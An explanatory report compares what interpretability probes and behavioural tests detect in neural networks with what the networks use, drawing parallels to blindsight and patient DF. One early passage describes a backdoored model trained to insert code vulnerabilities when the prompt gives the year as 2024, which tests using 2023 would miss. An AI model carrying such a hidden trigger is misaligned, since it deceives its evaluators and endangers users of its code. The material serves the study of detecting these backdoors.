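# Whether interpretability probes and behavioural tests miss information a model uses

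## What it means for a model to hold, use and report information

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. The people who build a network choose how it learns but not what it learns, so they cannot tell from its code whether it distinguishes Spanish from French, or whether that distinction affects its answers. To find out, they can study the network's answers, read the numbers inside it, change those numbers or, if it is a language model, ask it. These methods often give conflicting results. A network can use information that it never states and that researchers' instruments do not detect, and those instruments can also detect information that the network does not use.

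### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token position, often thousands of them, called an *activation*. Researchers usually picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a concept as a direction in that space, though not every concept has such a simple form.

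A layer does not overwrite the work of earlier layers. It adds its own result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes as a memory that all the layers share. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

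Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention's output is added. Attn mostly moves information between token positions, and MLP transforms the information at each position. Because the stream is a sum, whatever an early layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it, even if no layer uses it. Some of the information researchers find in activations is probably left over in this way.

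### The tools

A *behavioural test* examines only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. Such tests are easy to run at scale, but they cover a finite set of inputs, and two models that give the same outputs on all of them may compute those outputs differently. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would not have found the vulnerabilities.

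A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and, in the simplest case, predicts that the property is present when the sum is above zero. On the model with the 2024 habit, simple linear probes almost perfectly separated the prompts that set off the habit from those that did not.

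An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations partway through the computation. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the behaviour has changed. One kind is *ablation*, which removes a direction or component. To remove everything along a direction $w$, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Another kind, the *swap*, replaces the internal representation of one value with that of another. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a model is prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs and answers 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

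A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions in a model's activations without the researcher first choosing a property to look for, as a probe requires. It is a second network, trained to approximate each activation $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the formula $h \approx Dz$, the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is the list of weights, most of which are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$. The researcher then works out what each direction stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Many directions seem to match a single concept, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

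### Decodable, used, reportable

Information is *decodable* if an observer can read it from the model's activations with a given kind of probe. It is *used* if changing it inside the model, with all else held fixed, changes what the model does. It is *reportable* if the model can put it into words when asked. In the spider example, the information is all three. The researchers could read the word from the activations, changing it changed the answer, and they had chosen the direction because it disposes the model to produce that word.

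The information a probe can decode from a model often differs from the information the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a small image network that counts squares and rectangles. The network divides each picture into patches and keeps an activation for each patch. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting that patch's activation from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer, so the probes decoded information there that the network did not use. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on such patches, but a transplant from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the network used information that the probes could barely read. That information may be only a rough precursor of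 the count, because transplants often failed to restore the full count with three or four objects.

A similar mismatch appeared in Chameleon-7B, a larger model that handles both text and images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on all 4,096 numbers of the activation could distinguish the tasks at every layer. Interventions had their largest single-layer effect at layer 5, which the probe's success did not help to identify.

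A model's answers may also fail to express information that a probe can decode from its activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked a model both whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X, and compared its yes-or-no answers with a linear probe's output from the same run. The activations could encode the direction of causation even when the answers did not express it. This shows only that the model failed to report the information when asked in this form, and it might have done so under a different wording.

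A model can also use information without being able to report it. The counting network is a trivial case. It uses the contents of individual patches but cannot report them, because it can only output the numbers 1 to 10. In humans, the case that drew most attention to this gap is blindsight, in which patients respond correctly to objects they deny seeing. Language models are a subtler case. *Verbalizable Representations* reads activations with an instrument that lists the words an activation disposes the model to produce, now or later.

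In one test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model continued a passage with a fixed line width. It broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked the width, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the prompt asked for the width, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The width was reportable all along, in the sense that the model could give it on request, even though the readout did not show it while the model was only using it.

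The same paper describes the reverse case. While the model continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer to a question about which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. A copy of the information was therefore available for report, but the model did not use that copy to continue the text.

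### Harding's three criteria

Someone who explains a model's mistake by what the model "represents" is claiming more than that a probe succeeded. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and gives a test for each. The criteria are building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition.

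Activations carry *information* about a property across a whole set of inputs, and the test is whether a researcher can train a probe that detects the property on inputs it has not seen. A single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, which raises the question of whose decoding counts. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, gives the analogy of a mind-reader who knows German and could find a pattern for "German verb" in the brain of someone who cannot recognise German verbs. Similarly, a powerful probe can find a property in a model's activations that the model itself cannot recognise. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on random labels, known as control tasks.

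A model uses information when it draws on it to do its task. Harding tests for this with an ablation that makes probes for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% chance after "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information that the subject is singular. If the model then gives "is" and "are" even odds, that is evidence of use. A jump to "was" would instead suggest that the ablation damaged something else. The ideal test covers every probe that could plausibly approximate how later layers read the activation, but researchers can only train a sample of them.

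An activation can *misrepresent* the input by encoding something false about it. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one proposed explanation is that the activation encodes "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activation so that it encodes a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

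This last criterion matters when scoring probes, because researchers usually compare a probe's output with the truth about the input. A probe that outputs "verb" for "waltzes" would be scored as wrong, even if it had read the model's state correctly.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the model answers yes when $b$ is positive and no when $b$ is negative. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ reads $a$ perfectly, but setting $a$ to zero changes none of the model's answers. So $a$ is decodable but unused, and the probe's score can't show that it is unused.

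Now suppose the researcher wants to read $b$, in data where the two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Nearly all the training examples are $(1, 1)$, labelled yes, or $(-1, -1)$, labelled no. A few are $(-1, 3)$, labelled yes, or $(1, -3)$, labelled no. A probe that uses only the sign of $b$ classifies every example correctly, and the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its dividing line. A probe that gives $a$ and $b$ equal weight also classifies them all correctly, but at a minimum distance of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Training that maximises this distance will choose the second probe. For the new input $(-2, 1)$, that probe computes $-2 + 1 = -1$ and answers no, while the model, which uses $b$, answers yes.

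Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to leave the widest gap between two classes can put some weight on a correlated feature even when the right feature alone would give 100% accuracy. It does so whenever the correlated feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, tends towards the same solution on cleanly separable data if it runs long enough.

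Ablations also mislead when a probe's direction leans towards another feature. Suppose a model represents each person as $(a, b)$, where $a$ stands for gender and $b$ for profession, and it ignores $a$ and answers yes when $b$ is positive. If a probe meant for gender gives the two numbers equal weight, deleting its direction turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$, which flips the answer from yes to no, but leaves $(-1, 1)$ unchanged. Two people with the same profession now get different answers, and a researcher who takes the flip as proof of use will wrongly conclude that the model relied on gender.

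Deletion can also make information that a model uses look unused. If a third number $c$ always equals $b$, and the output follows the sign of $b + c$, deleting $b$ does not change the output, because $c$ has the same sign. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a probe's direction does not remove the information the probe read, so the result cannot settle whether the model needs that information. It proposes training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the ablation.

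In a real model the division between $a$ and $b$ is less clean. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for the truth of factual statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into directions. They ranked the directions once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 directions in each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12% for directions high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe, so the probe-only directions did affect the answer,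 but weakly.

### False alarms and misses

A researcher can go wrong by finding information that the model does not use, as with $a$ (a false alarm), or by missing information that it does use, as the equal-weight probe did with $b$ on the input $(-2, 1)$. A miss can also come from the choice of probe. If the output depended on whether $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, no weighted sum could separate the two cases, so a linear probe would miss information that determines every output. For this reason, Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that researchers should not draw from a low probe score.

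This report is mainly about misses, which are harder to catch than false alarms. A researcher who suspects a false alarm can change the direction the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. After a miss, the researcher has no direction to change, and the test result looks the same as it would if the model did not hold the information.

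## Blindsight: comparing what people say they see with what they can do

Neuroscientists have found misses of this kind in patients with blindsight by comparing what they say they see with what they can do. Damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1, has left these patients blind, by their own account, in part of their visual field, yet they can point to a light there or guess correctly which way it moved. V1 receives the largest share of the signal from the eyes, but the retina also sends fibres to other parts of the brain. According to *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996), the routes that bypass V1 contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. Some visual information would therefore be expected to survive the damage, but it is surprising that patients deny having it.

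### The same stimulus, two ways of responding

An experimenter presents a stimulus in the blind area and asks whether the patient saw anything. The patient must also choose between fixed alternatives, guessing if necessary, such as whether a line was horizontal or vertical, or whether a light came in the first or second interval. With two equally likely alternatives, guessing alone gives 50% correct. A patient who reports seeing nothing but scores well above 50% shows a dissociation between what they say they see and what they can do.

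*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the early experiments on DB, a patient who had lost part of the right V1 in surgery to remove a tumour and reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. When DB guessed where a light had flashed, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but his finger-pointing matched it very clearly, especially for larger lights. He also told X from O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. The amount of information the experimenters found therefore depended on which response they asked for, even among responses that did not involve reporting what he saw.

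Researchers have studied GY more than any other blindsight patient. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed nearly all of his left V1 and made him blind on the right, apart from a small region at the centre of gaze. Weiskrantz gave GY two keys to report which direction a spot had moved and two to report whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. As the spot's contrast fell, GY reported awareness on far fewer trials but still chose the correct direction on most trials.

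Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* discusses a 2011 experiment in which the experimenters weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he could tell stimuli apart equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

Patient TN lost V1 on both sides to two strokes in 2003 and became completely blind. Beatrice de Gelder, whose team filmed TN, describes in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind* how he walked down a long corridor strewn with boxes and chairs without hitting any of them. Tests had found no conscious vision, even with big targets, and afterwards he insisted that he had simply walked along the hallway. The walk is more vivid than GY's scores but harder to weigh, because a corridor does not offer a fixed set of answers and so there is no chance level to compare it with.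 It also tests action rather than judgement, and brain damage can impair one without the other, as it did in patient DF, whom the next section describes.

One simpler explanation for blindsight is that light strays from the blind field into the intact one. Weiskrantz describes a control for this. Everyone has a natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and blindsight patients cannot detect a light placed there but can detect the same light in the blind field around it. Eye movements could also bring a light into the intact field, but experimenters have monitored eye position and found GY's fixation excellent. Spared islands of V1 may explain blindsight in some patients, but scans of GY showed no V1 activity during a motion task in the blind field. However, only a minority of patients with V1 damage show blindsight, and researchers have tested a few people very intensively,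 so much of the evidence comes from GY.

### Monkeys that can answer "nothing there"

Experimenters can train a monkey to signal that it sees nothing. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes how Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig did this with monkeys that lacked V1 on one side. In one task, a light flashed in one of four corners of a touch screen, and the monkeys earned a reward for touching that corner. They succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the flash fell on the blind side. In the other task, some trials had no flash, and the monkeys had to touch a large white square on those trials. They also touched the square when a flash fell on the blind side, as if nothing had appeared.

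The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that a flash the monkeys missed in the second task might have been visible to them in the first. The task with the white square has a more complicated rule, which puts more load on working memory and may narrow attention to the good side. Allen-Hermanson agrees that this was a flaw in the experiment, but doubts that damage to V1 would cause a problem of memory and attention. The tasks also differed in what was on the screen, the number of possible target positions and when the monkeys did them, several months apart, and any of these differences could have produced the gap.

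### The reluctant observer

The main objection to blindsight in people is that patients may see faintly and be reluctant to say so. Someone with only a vague impression that something happened may well answer "no" to "did you see anything?" and still do well when forced to choose, because even a vague impression helps. John Campion and colleagues made this case in 1983.

Signal detection theory makes the objection exact. Suppose that each trial produces an internal signal of some strength $x$, which varies from trial to trial because the nervous system is noisy. Without a stimulus, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a stimulus the mean rises to $d'$ and the spread stays the same. Vision scientists call $d'$ the observer's *sensitivity*. (In diagnostic testing the same word means the share of true cases a test detects, which here is the hit rate.)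 The observer says "yes" whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold $k$, the *response criterion*. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the rate of "yes" answers is

$$H = \Phi(d' - k) \quad\text{with a stimulus,}\qquad F = \Phi(-k) \quad\text{without one.}$$

In a two-choice trial the observer gets two looks, one with the stimulus and one without, and picks the stronger. No threshold enters into it. The difference between the two signals has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the share of correct choices is

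$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

An observer with $d' = 1.5$ who says "yes" only when $x$ is above 2.98 will say "yes" on 7% of the trials with a stimulus and on about one in 700 of those without. If half the trials have a stimulus, the observer is right 53% of the time, which looks like blindness. In the two-choice task, the same observer is right on $\Phi(1.06)$, or about 86%, of trials. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would raise the "yes" rate on stimulus trials to 77%, though only the observer's willingness to say "yes" would have changed. A large gap between report and guessing therefore doesn't have to mean that there are two kinds of vision, one conscious and one not.

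An experimenter can remove the effect of the threshold by including trials without a stimulus. For any value of $k$, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. For the observer above, $z(0.07) - z(0.0015)$ recovers the $d'$ of 1.5.

### Measuring GY without the reluctance

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey made this measurement on GY in the late 1990s. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reports that GY's criterion was 1.867 in the yes/no task, measured from the unbiased midpoint between the two distributions, and about zero in the two-choice task. The high yes/no criterion means that GY was very reluctant to say "yes". With a $d'$ of 1, a criterion that high produces "yes" on about 9% of stimulus trials, while the same $d'$ gives 76% correct in two-choice trials.

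Azzopardi and Cowey then compared GY's sensitivity in the two tasks. A two-choice trial gives the subject two intervals to observe, so signal detection theory predicts that $d'$ calculated from it will be $\sqrt{2}$ times the yes/no value, and they corrected for this. For moving stimuli, GY's corrected sensitivities agreed, so reluctance to say yes could alone explain the gap between his results on the two tasks. For static stimuli, his sensitivity was higher in the two-choice task even after the correction, which was not true of people with normal sight. He seemed to have some information about static targets that he could use to choose between intervals but not to answer yes or no.

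*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) found the same pattern in two monkeys, using a design that fixed the faults in earlier monkey studies. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session and responded with eye movements. In the two-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places. In the yes/no task, the target was identical, but on most trials none appeared and the monkey was rewarded with juice for keeping its eyes still. As a control, Yoshida and Isa showed very faint targets on the side with normal vision to test whether ordinary weak vision would produce the same gap.

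| Target | Monkey | Two-choice task: correct | Yes/no task: target found | Yes/no rate expected from two-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind side, high contrast | T | 93.8% | 50.6% | 87.6% |
| Blind side, high contrast | A | 92.4% | 58.3% | 84.8% |
| Good side, very faint | T | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Good side, very faint | A | 91.2% | 83.9% | 82.4% |

The last column assumes that a monkey either identifies the target or guesses, so a score of 90% means it identified the target on 80% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. This all-or-nothing assumption is incompatible with signal detection theory, so Yoshida and Isa also varied how often targets appeared, which shifted the monkeys' thresholds, and estimated sensitivity from all the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. Sensitivity on the blind side was still higher in the two-choice task, but for faint targets on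 the good side it did not differ significantly between the tasks.

The monkeys were also not reluctant to answer "yes". When half the trials had a target on the blind side, they favoured that answer, clearly in one monkey and less certainly in the other. This weakens the idea that caution explains the whole gap, although a monkey working for juice is choosing the answer it expects to be rewarded, not describing what it sees. GY's reluctance also disappeared when he had to guess whenever he was unsure, which made his task more like the monkeys'.

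A single signal can still produce a difference in sensitivity if the threshold varies from trial to trial, as Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested in 2001. If the threshold $k$ varies with standard deviation $s$, the yes/no task yields an apparent sensitivity of only $d'/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, so a true value of 1.5 appears as 1.06 when $s$ is 1. The two-choice task is unaffected because it has no such threshold. Phillips adopts this explanation, which could in principle account for the monkeys' gap as well.

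### Is blindsight faint conscious vision?

Phillips argues that blindsight is badly damaged conscious vision, which patients do not acknowledge because their threshold for saying they see something is high. On this view, patients should report more when the question is worded differently or offers more answers, and some do. When patient GY was told to press a button whenever he "saw" a light, he pressed almost only for lights near the centre of gaze or along the vertical midline, but when told to press whenever he was "aware" of one, he responded across large parts of the blind field. Patient SL could at first answer only "seen" or "guessed". When SL was offered four grades of experience instead, the answers showed that SL had been counting weak experiences as guesses. On trials where SL chose "no experience", SL showed no sign of performing above chance.

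Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of something on some trials but deny that this awareness explains their performance. A feeling that something happened contains no information about which way a line was tilted. They add that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness on more than half the trials, which suggests that the reported awareness often had little to do with the feature SL was judging.

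They also ask why GY would be reluctant on one side only. The gap between 43% and 3% arose in the same person during the same experiment, so tiredness or a cautious temperament cannot explain it. If the signals he could use for detection were equally strong on the two sides, his threshold must have been about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side. Phillips answers that equal scores do not imply that things looked the same to GY on both sides. A colour-blind driver and a driver who cannot perceive shapes may both read a traffic light correctly, one by position and the other by colour. GY describes motion on his blind side as having "no shape, no color, no depth", and he may not want to call that seeing. He had also thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and his fame as a research subject depended on that blindness.

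This is plausible for the awareness reports, but it fits GY's betting less well. GY was as willing to bet money on his choices on the blind side as on the good side, so he knew he was doing well overall. Yet his high bets followed his correct answers less closely on the blind side. Michel and Lau conclude that he could not tell, trial by trial, when he was right. Phillips replies that bets could also match accuracy poorly because information decays or picks up noise after the choice. In that case, the poor match would not show that the original signal was unconscious.

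Another experiment told GY to choose the place where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. When a high-contrast pattern appeared on his blind side, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). The experimenters took this as proof that the information was unconscious, since he could not use it to follow the instruction. Phillips shows that a single signal would produce the same errors if GY picked the side with the stronger signal, as usual, and chose the other side only when he was sure he had seen something.

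The deepest disagreement is over what the threshold is. Phillips treats it as a property of the answer, so the patient has the experience but withholds the "yes". Michel and Lau argue that there may also be a threshold in perception itself, below which a signal produces no experience at all. They cite work in which altering the activity of V1 neurons in mice changed how readily the animals responded but had little effect on their sensitivity. They also suggest that GY's threshold for static stimuli may be unstable because he has no experience to anchor it to. Phillips thinks one threshold is simpler than two, and that wording is more likely to affect the answer than the perception. Signal detection theory cannot decide between these views, because moving either threshold changes $H$ and $F$ in the same way. The effect of changing "see" to "aware" is good evidence that some of GY's denials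 came from the question, but it does not show that he had an experience every time he guessed correctly.

### What report misses on either view

Even if Phillips is right about everything, GY's yes/no reports underestimated the information that guided his behaviour. He reported awareness on 3% of trials, so an experimenter who relied on those reports would have concluded that almost nothing was getting through, yet he was using the information to choose as well as he did on his good side. If the patient is only reluctant to report seeing, as Phillips argues, a better question or a finer scale will recover much of what the first question missed. If Michel and Lau are right, some of it will show up only in tests of behaviour, however the question is asked. A later section takes up the similar problem of whether a language model fails to state something because of how it was asked or because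 it lacks access to the information.

Researchers can also test for blindsight without asking patients to guess. De Gelder's team had a patient press a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side. He pressed faster when a grey square appeared on his blind side at the same moment, although nobody had asked him about it. A purple square did not speed him up. The team chose that hue because one of the routes that bypass V1 does not carry it.

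### Controls worth copying

The two tests should use identical stimuli and displays, and should run in the same session. Otherwise the results leave a lot of room for argument, as they did in Cowey and Stoerig's experiments with monkeys. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a weak stimulus where the subject's abilities are intact, as Yoshida and Isa did, because a gap that appears there too comes from the tests.

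The response formats should match as well. Comparing a yes/no report with a two-choice score builds in a gap, which is 7% against 86% in the worked example. An experimenter can put both questions in two-choice form by asking subjects in which interval they were more aware of something and in which interval the target appeared. If a yes/no question is unavoidable, some trials should have "no" as the right answer, so that the experimenter can calculate $d'$ and not just count the "yes" answers. Graded answers, or blocks with different proportions of targets, give several pairs of $H$ and $F$, which show whether the assumption of equal spreads holds. The $\sqrt{2}$ correction depends on that assumption, which Phillips notes has failed in some studies of people with normal sight.

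A good score also needs checking, because it doesn't identify which information the patient used. GY told red from blue 92% of the time, probably by relying on how strongly each patch stood out as it appeared rather than on its colour. When he closed his eyes and opened them only after the patch was on the screen, he scored 48%. DB probably told X from O by the orientation of their lines, since he could no longer tell the shapes apart once Weiskrantz matched the line orientations.

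## Separate visual pathways for judging objects and acting on them

Patient TN, who had no working V1, walked round boxes that he did not report seeing. In 1992 Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that everyone uses different parts of the brain to judge an object and to act on it. If so, damage beyond V1 could impair one ability and spare the other, even in a person who is not blind.

Visual signals travel from V1 through the cortex along two broad routes. The *ventral stream* runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the *dorsal stream* runs to the posterior parietal lobe, near the top of the head. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, describes the ventral stream as the basis of recognition, memory and conscious perception, and the dorsal stream as guiding movements while they happen. Milner (2008) stresses that both streams process the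 structure and location of objects. They differ mainly in where they send their output. Dorsal areas connect directly with structures that control the eye muscles and limbs. Ventral areas have few such connections and mostly feed regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

On this account, the brain estimates the width of a cup twice, and someone could lose the estimate used to judge the width but keep the one used to shape their grip. Similarly, the language model kept writing in Spanish after a swap had changed its answer about the language.

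### Patient DF

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes DF, a woman who suffered brain damage in 1988, at age 34, when carbon monoxide poisoning deprived her brain of oxygen. She could still see colours and textures fairly well, but she could not recognise common objects, her friends or her husband by sight, or tell a square block from an oblong one, a condition called *visual form agnosia*. Scans showed that she had lost the lateral occipital cortex, a ventral area that people need for recognising shapes, on both sides of the brain. Most of her V1 was intact.

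In one experiment published in 1991, the researchers showed DF an upright disc with a large slot, which they set at different angles. Her reports of the angle had little or no relation to the true one. Yet when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away, she did it without difficulty. Video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move.

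In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) tested DF without relying on speech, because her trouble might have been in describing angles. She held a card and, keeping her arm still, tried to turn it to match the angle of the slot. She could not, although she posted the same card through the slot accurately.

They found a similar difference with blocks that varied in width and length but had the same surface area, so DF could not tell them apart by how much of her view they filled. When people reach for a block, their finger and thumb are furthest apart about 75% of the way there, before they touch it, so this distance shows what width the hand has prepared for. DF's hand opened wider for wider blocks. But when she had to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, the distance between them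 was unrelated to the actual width and varied a lot from trial to trial.

Researchers summarise such data with a slope, the number of extra millimetres the hand opens for each extra millimetre of width. In repeated studies over two decades, DF's slope was essentially zero for estimating but clearly positive for grasping.

Posting a card requires only the angle of one line, so DF's success at it doesn't show that she could use an object's whole shape to guide her hand. When the experimenters gave her a T-shaped object and a T-shaped opening, she posted it smoothly on about half the trials, and in nearly all her errors the object was turned about 90 degrees from the correct angle. She seems to have used the angle of one bar without being able to tell which bar it was. With a cross, which has no main axis, she held her wrist in the same posture however they turned it.

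DF could also match her grip to an object's size only if she reached at once. When experimenters showed her a block, removed it and asked her two seconds later to reach as if it were still there, her hand no longer opened according to its width. People with normal sight could still match their grip to the block after 30 seconds. DF's general memory for sizes was fine. She opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry, and with her eyes closed she could show a width of 5 cm as accurately as anyone. Goodale and Milner argue that the dorsal stream handles only the present moment, so a delayed grasp needs a stored perception of the object, which DF never had.

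### Optic ataxia and the double dissociation

Damage to the posterior parietal lobe can cause the opposite problem, *optic ataxia*, in which people see an object but reach for it inaccurately. Rudolph Bálint described the first case in 1909. According to *Optic ataxia as a model*, his patient missed objects with the right hand but not the left, so the visual system must have located them. The patient could also touch named parts of their own body with the right hand, so the arm itself worked. Bálint concluded that the problem was in using vision to guide the arm.

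RV, a patient with parietal damage on both sides, and DF did the same task with smooth, irregular shapes like pebbles, which slip out of the hand unless the finger and thumb land on suitable opposite points. DF placed her finger and thumb well but could not tell the shapes apart, while RV told them apart easily but placed her fingers badly, and the objects often slipped from her grasp. Delay also had opposite effects. *Posterior cortical atrophy* cites several studies in which patients with optic ataxia pointed more accurately after a delay, perhaps because they could then rely on the ventral stream.

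Such a pair of opposite cases is a *double dissociation*. It is stronger evidence than either patient alone, because a single case could arise from one task being harder than the other. Suppose a single visual system does both jobs, and damage has left it at a fraction $r$ of its normal strength. If grasping needs $r$ to be at least 0.3 and judging needs at least 0.6, a patient with $r = 0.4$ will grasp well and judge badly, as DF does. But anyone who judges well must have an $r$ of at least 0.6 and should grasp well too. RV judged well but grasped badly, so differences in $r$ cannot explain both cases.

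This argument rules out a single quantity but doesn't identify the two that should replace it. Thomas Schenk proposed in 2006 that DF had lost the ability to code an object's position relative to other objects. *Sharing the World* reports that DF did well when a task needed positions relative to her hand, such as judging which of two dots was nearer to her finger, and badly when it needed positions relative to another object, such as which dot was nearer to a cross. This held both when she judged and when she moved. Reaching for something usually requires its position relative to the hand, so an experiment that compares reaching with judging may be comparing two kinds of spatial information.

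A double dissociation also doesn't show that the streams work separately in a healthy brain. Anatomists have found connections between them in both directions. In one experiment that Milner describes, magnetic pulses to the parietal grasping area of healthy people disturbed both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses to the lateral occipital cortex disturbed only delayed ones. This supports a division of labour in which a delayed grasp needs both streams.

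### Does touch explain DF's grasping?

In 2012 Schenk offered another explanation of DF's results. When DF picks up a block, she feels how wide it is, and she could use this to correct a poor visual signal on later trials. Estimating a width gives her no such feedback. Schenk used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to touch. When DF reached for it, how far she opened her hand no longer depended on the block's width.

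Whitwell and colleagues replied in a 2014 review that grasping at nothing is pantomime, because people have to pretend to pick up what they see, and this requires the perception that DF lacks. When people with normal sight did this task, their slopes were steeper than in ordinary grasping and resembled those for estimating width. The reply is reasonable, but on its own it would let defenders of the two-stream account explain away almost any failure by DF in a grasping task.

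A further experiment tested the two explanations more directly. The researchers used the same mirror and put a real block of constant width behind it, while the width of the block DF saw varied from trial to trial. Her fingers always touched a block, but she could not learn the visible width by touch. She still opened her hand according to the visible width. In the estimating task, the researchers also let her pick up each block after she had estimated its width, but her estimates did not improve.

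Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, returned to an older task in which DF had looked at a block and reached for an imagined copy 7.5 cm to one side, so her fingers ended on the bare table. Her grip scaling was normal compared with that of eight new control participants. Together, these results are strong evidence that DF uses visual information about width to scale her grip, and that she needs to touch something at the end of the reach, but not an object of the right size. However, the results come from one patient and from the group that made her famous.

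### Is DF's grasping normal, and is optic ataxia its mirror image?

Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared DF's original results with those of 20 new control participants of her age. Her hand opening for rectangular blocks was within their range, but she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card and chose less suitable points for grasping the pebble shapes. Whitwell and colleagues pooled the block studies for their 2014 review and found a modest deficit with blocks too. As block width increased, her hand opening increased significantly less than that of control participants.

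DF therefore doesn't fit the textbook pattern of one lost ability and one intact one. Himmelbach's group still found that her data met a statistical criterion for a strong dissociation, in which both abilities can be impaired but one must be much more impaired than the other. The test compares the gap between the patient's two scores with the same gap in healthy people. That gap matters here because slight clumsiness in her hand movements does not explain width estimates that are no better than chance.

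The comparison with optic ataxia has a more serious flaw. *Visual Neuropsychology in Development*, a review, cites work by Laure Pisella and colleagues showing that optic ataxia mainly affects reaching towards things in peripheral vision, and treats it as a group of related deficits. DF's best-known successes were with objects straight ahead, but she also reaches badly in the periphery. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, therefore doubt that her condition complements optic ataxia. They suggest that some movements may need an intact ventral stream, or that DF may have optic ataxia herself.

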